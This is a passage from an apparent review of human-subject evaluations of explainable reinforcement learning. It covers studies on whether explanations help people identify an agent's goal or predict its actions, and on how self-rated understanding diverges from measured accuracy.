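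Being able to predict an agent may also fail to improve how people work with it. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja and Ghuy, 2022) reports two experiments on people working with machine partners whose way of making decisions they did not know in advance. One examined how an abstraction of the partner's policy affected the team's performance. Not everyone benefited, and the benefits depended strongly on who was in the team. As in the highway experiment, an average over all participants can hide the people an explanation does not help.

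### Recognising what an agent is trying to achieve

Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so its goal was to lose a life as soon as possible.

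Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, choosing the agent's goal from four possibilities. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. None of the explanations was a causal model or a program, so the results do not show how well those would help people predict the agent. The results are more useful for testing whether people know when they have understood an explanation. The table compares accuracy with the average ratings participants gave afterwards.

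| Explanation | Goal identified, % | Self-rated understanding (1–5) | Self-rated ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0 | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Only the videos helped with all four goals. People who saw the reward forecast identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, because only that agent had negative expected rewards. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. People who read a description of the next action identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but they also tended to choose survival whatever the agent was doing. They chose it in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100.

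Saliency maps misled people, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people's ideas about which parts of the screen matter for each goal do not match the parts the network uses.

People's ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, though they predicted about as well with it as by guessing. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, even though their predictions with it were the second most accurate.

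People's confidence in individual answers predicted accuracy slightly better, but only for some explanations. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident, although the five answers with the lowest confidence rating did not fit this trend. With descriptions of the next action, only 21% of the very confident answers were correct. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 24% of those were correct.

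Four questions per explanation is few for judging one person, and some participants said the task or the explanations were confusing. The agents also sometimes played imperfectly, which could make their goals hard to recognise. Still, Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies of agents trained with different rewards that also found poor accuracy with high confidence.

### When correct answers say little about the explanation

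Objective scores can also mislead if people can answer without a faithful explanation. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, gave 270 people explanations of agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Some saw a graph summarising the agent's behaviour, some saw estimates of reward and risk at particular moments, and some saw both. They then said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

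For agents with a safety mechanism, people who had both kinds of explanation answered 77% of these questions correctly, compared with 74% for the graph alone and 69% for the estimates alone. But the combined graphs predicted only about a third of those agents' actions correctly. Participants had also watched videos of the agents, and their questions were broad enough to answer without knowing exactly which way an agent would move. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many questions people would have answered correctly from the videos alone.

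People can also do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Those who saw only the estimates for one of the safer agents answered 74% of the questions about it correctly. But when they had to say which of two agents was safer, one with the safety mechanism and one without, only 40% chose correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Choosing what to measure

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings show what people think of an explanation but not whether it helps them do anything. Ratings may also depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to first decide what an explanation is for and who will use it, and then measure what those people can do with it.

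In most of the experiments above, people's ratings did not reflect how well the explanations helped them predict the agent. Causal explanations in StarCraft II improved predictions without a significant rise in self-rated understanding. In the highway experiment, people preferred the format that helped least on average, and in Ms. Pacman, ratings were unrelated to accuracy. In the distal and world-model experiments, however, ratings rose along with performance. Ratings can therefore match performance, but researchers can only tell by measuring both.

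Ratings still matter. People may never read a program they dislike, however useful it would be, so preferences can affect whether they use an explanation at all. Confidence is also worth recording because someone who is confidently wrong after seeing an explanation may be worse off than someone who never saw one. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting both kinds of measure and checking whether they agree. They also recommend that every study include a group without explanations, as the StarCraft II and world-model experiments did.

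Each objective test suits some explanations better than others. Asking participants to predict the agent's next action is easy when there are few possible actions, and the experimenter can check the answer by running the policy. But the answer may be easy to guess, and knowing one action is little help in understanding a task that takes hundreds. The test also can't be used for explanations that mention the next action, since participants could copy it.

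Asking people to identify the agent's goal tests their understanding of its behaviour over a longer period, but it requires several agents with different rewards. It would not suit the causal explanations from an action influence model, because these typically state the goal at the end, with a phrase such as "the goal is to have more destroyed units". Gyevnar and Towers suggest also asking for intermediate goals, such as which bridge the agent is heading for. This suits long tasks better, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's intermediate goals. Response time is easy to record but noisy. In Ms. Pacman, people who took longer overall were only slightly more accurate.

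Gyevnar and Towers also describe a test in which participants have to change the situation so that the agent acts differently. Participants could choose among several altered states or edit the state themselves in a simulator, and running the policy on the new state would show whether they were right. Finding the smallest possible change can take a lot of computation, and an explanation that already contains the change would reveal the answer.

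For causal and programmatic explanations, this test would address the weakness of asking people to predict ordinary play. For example, to stop the StarCraft II agent that builds supply depots based on the game time from building them, people would have to change the time instead of adding depots. The StarCraft II and highway experiments did not include such a test.
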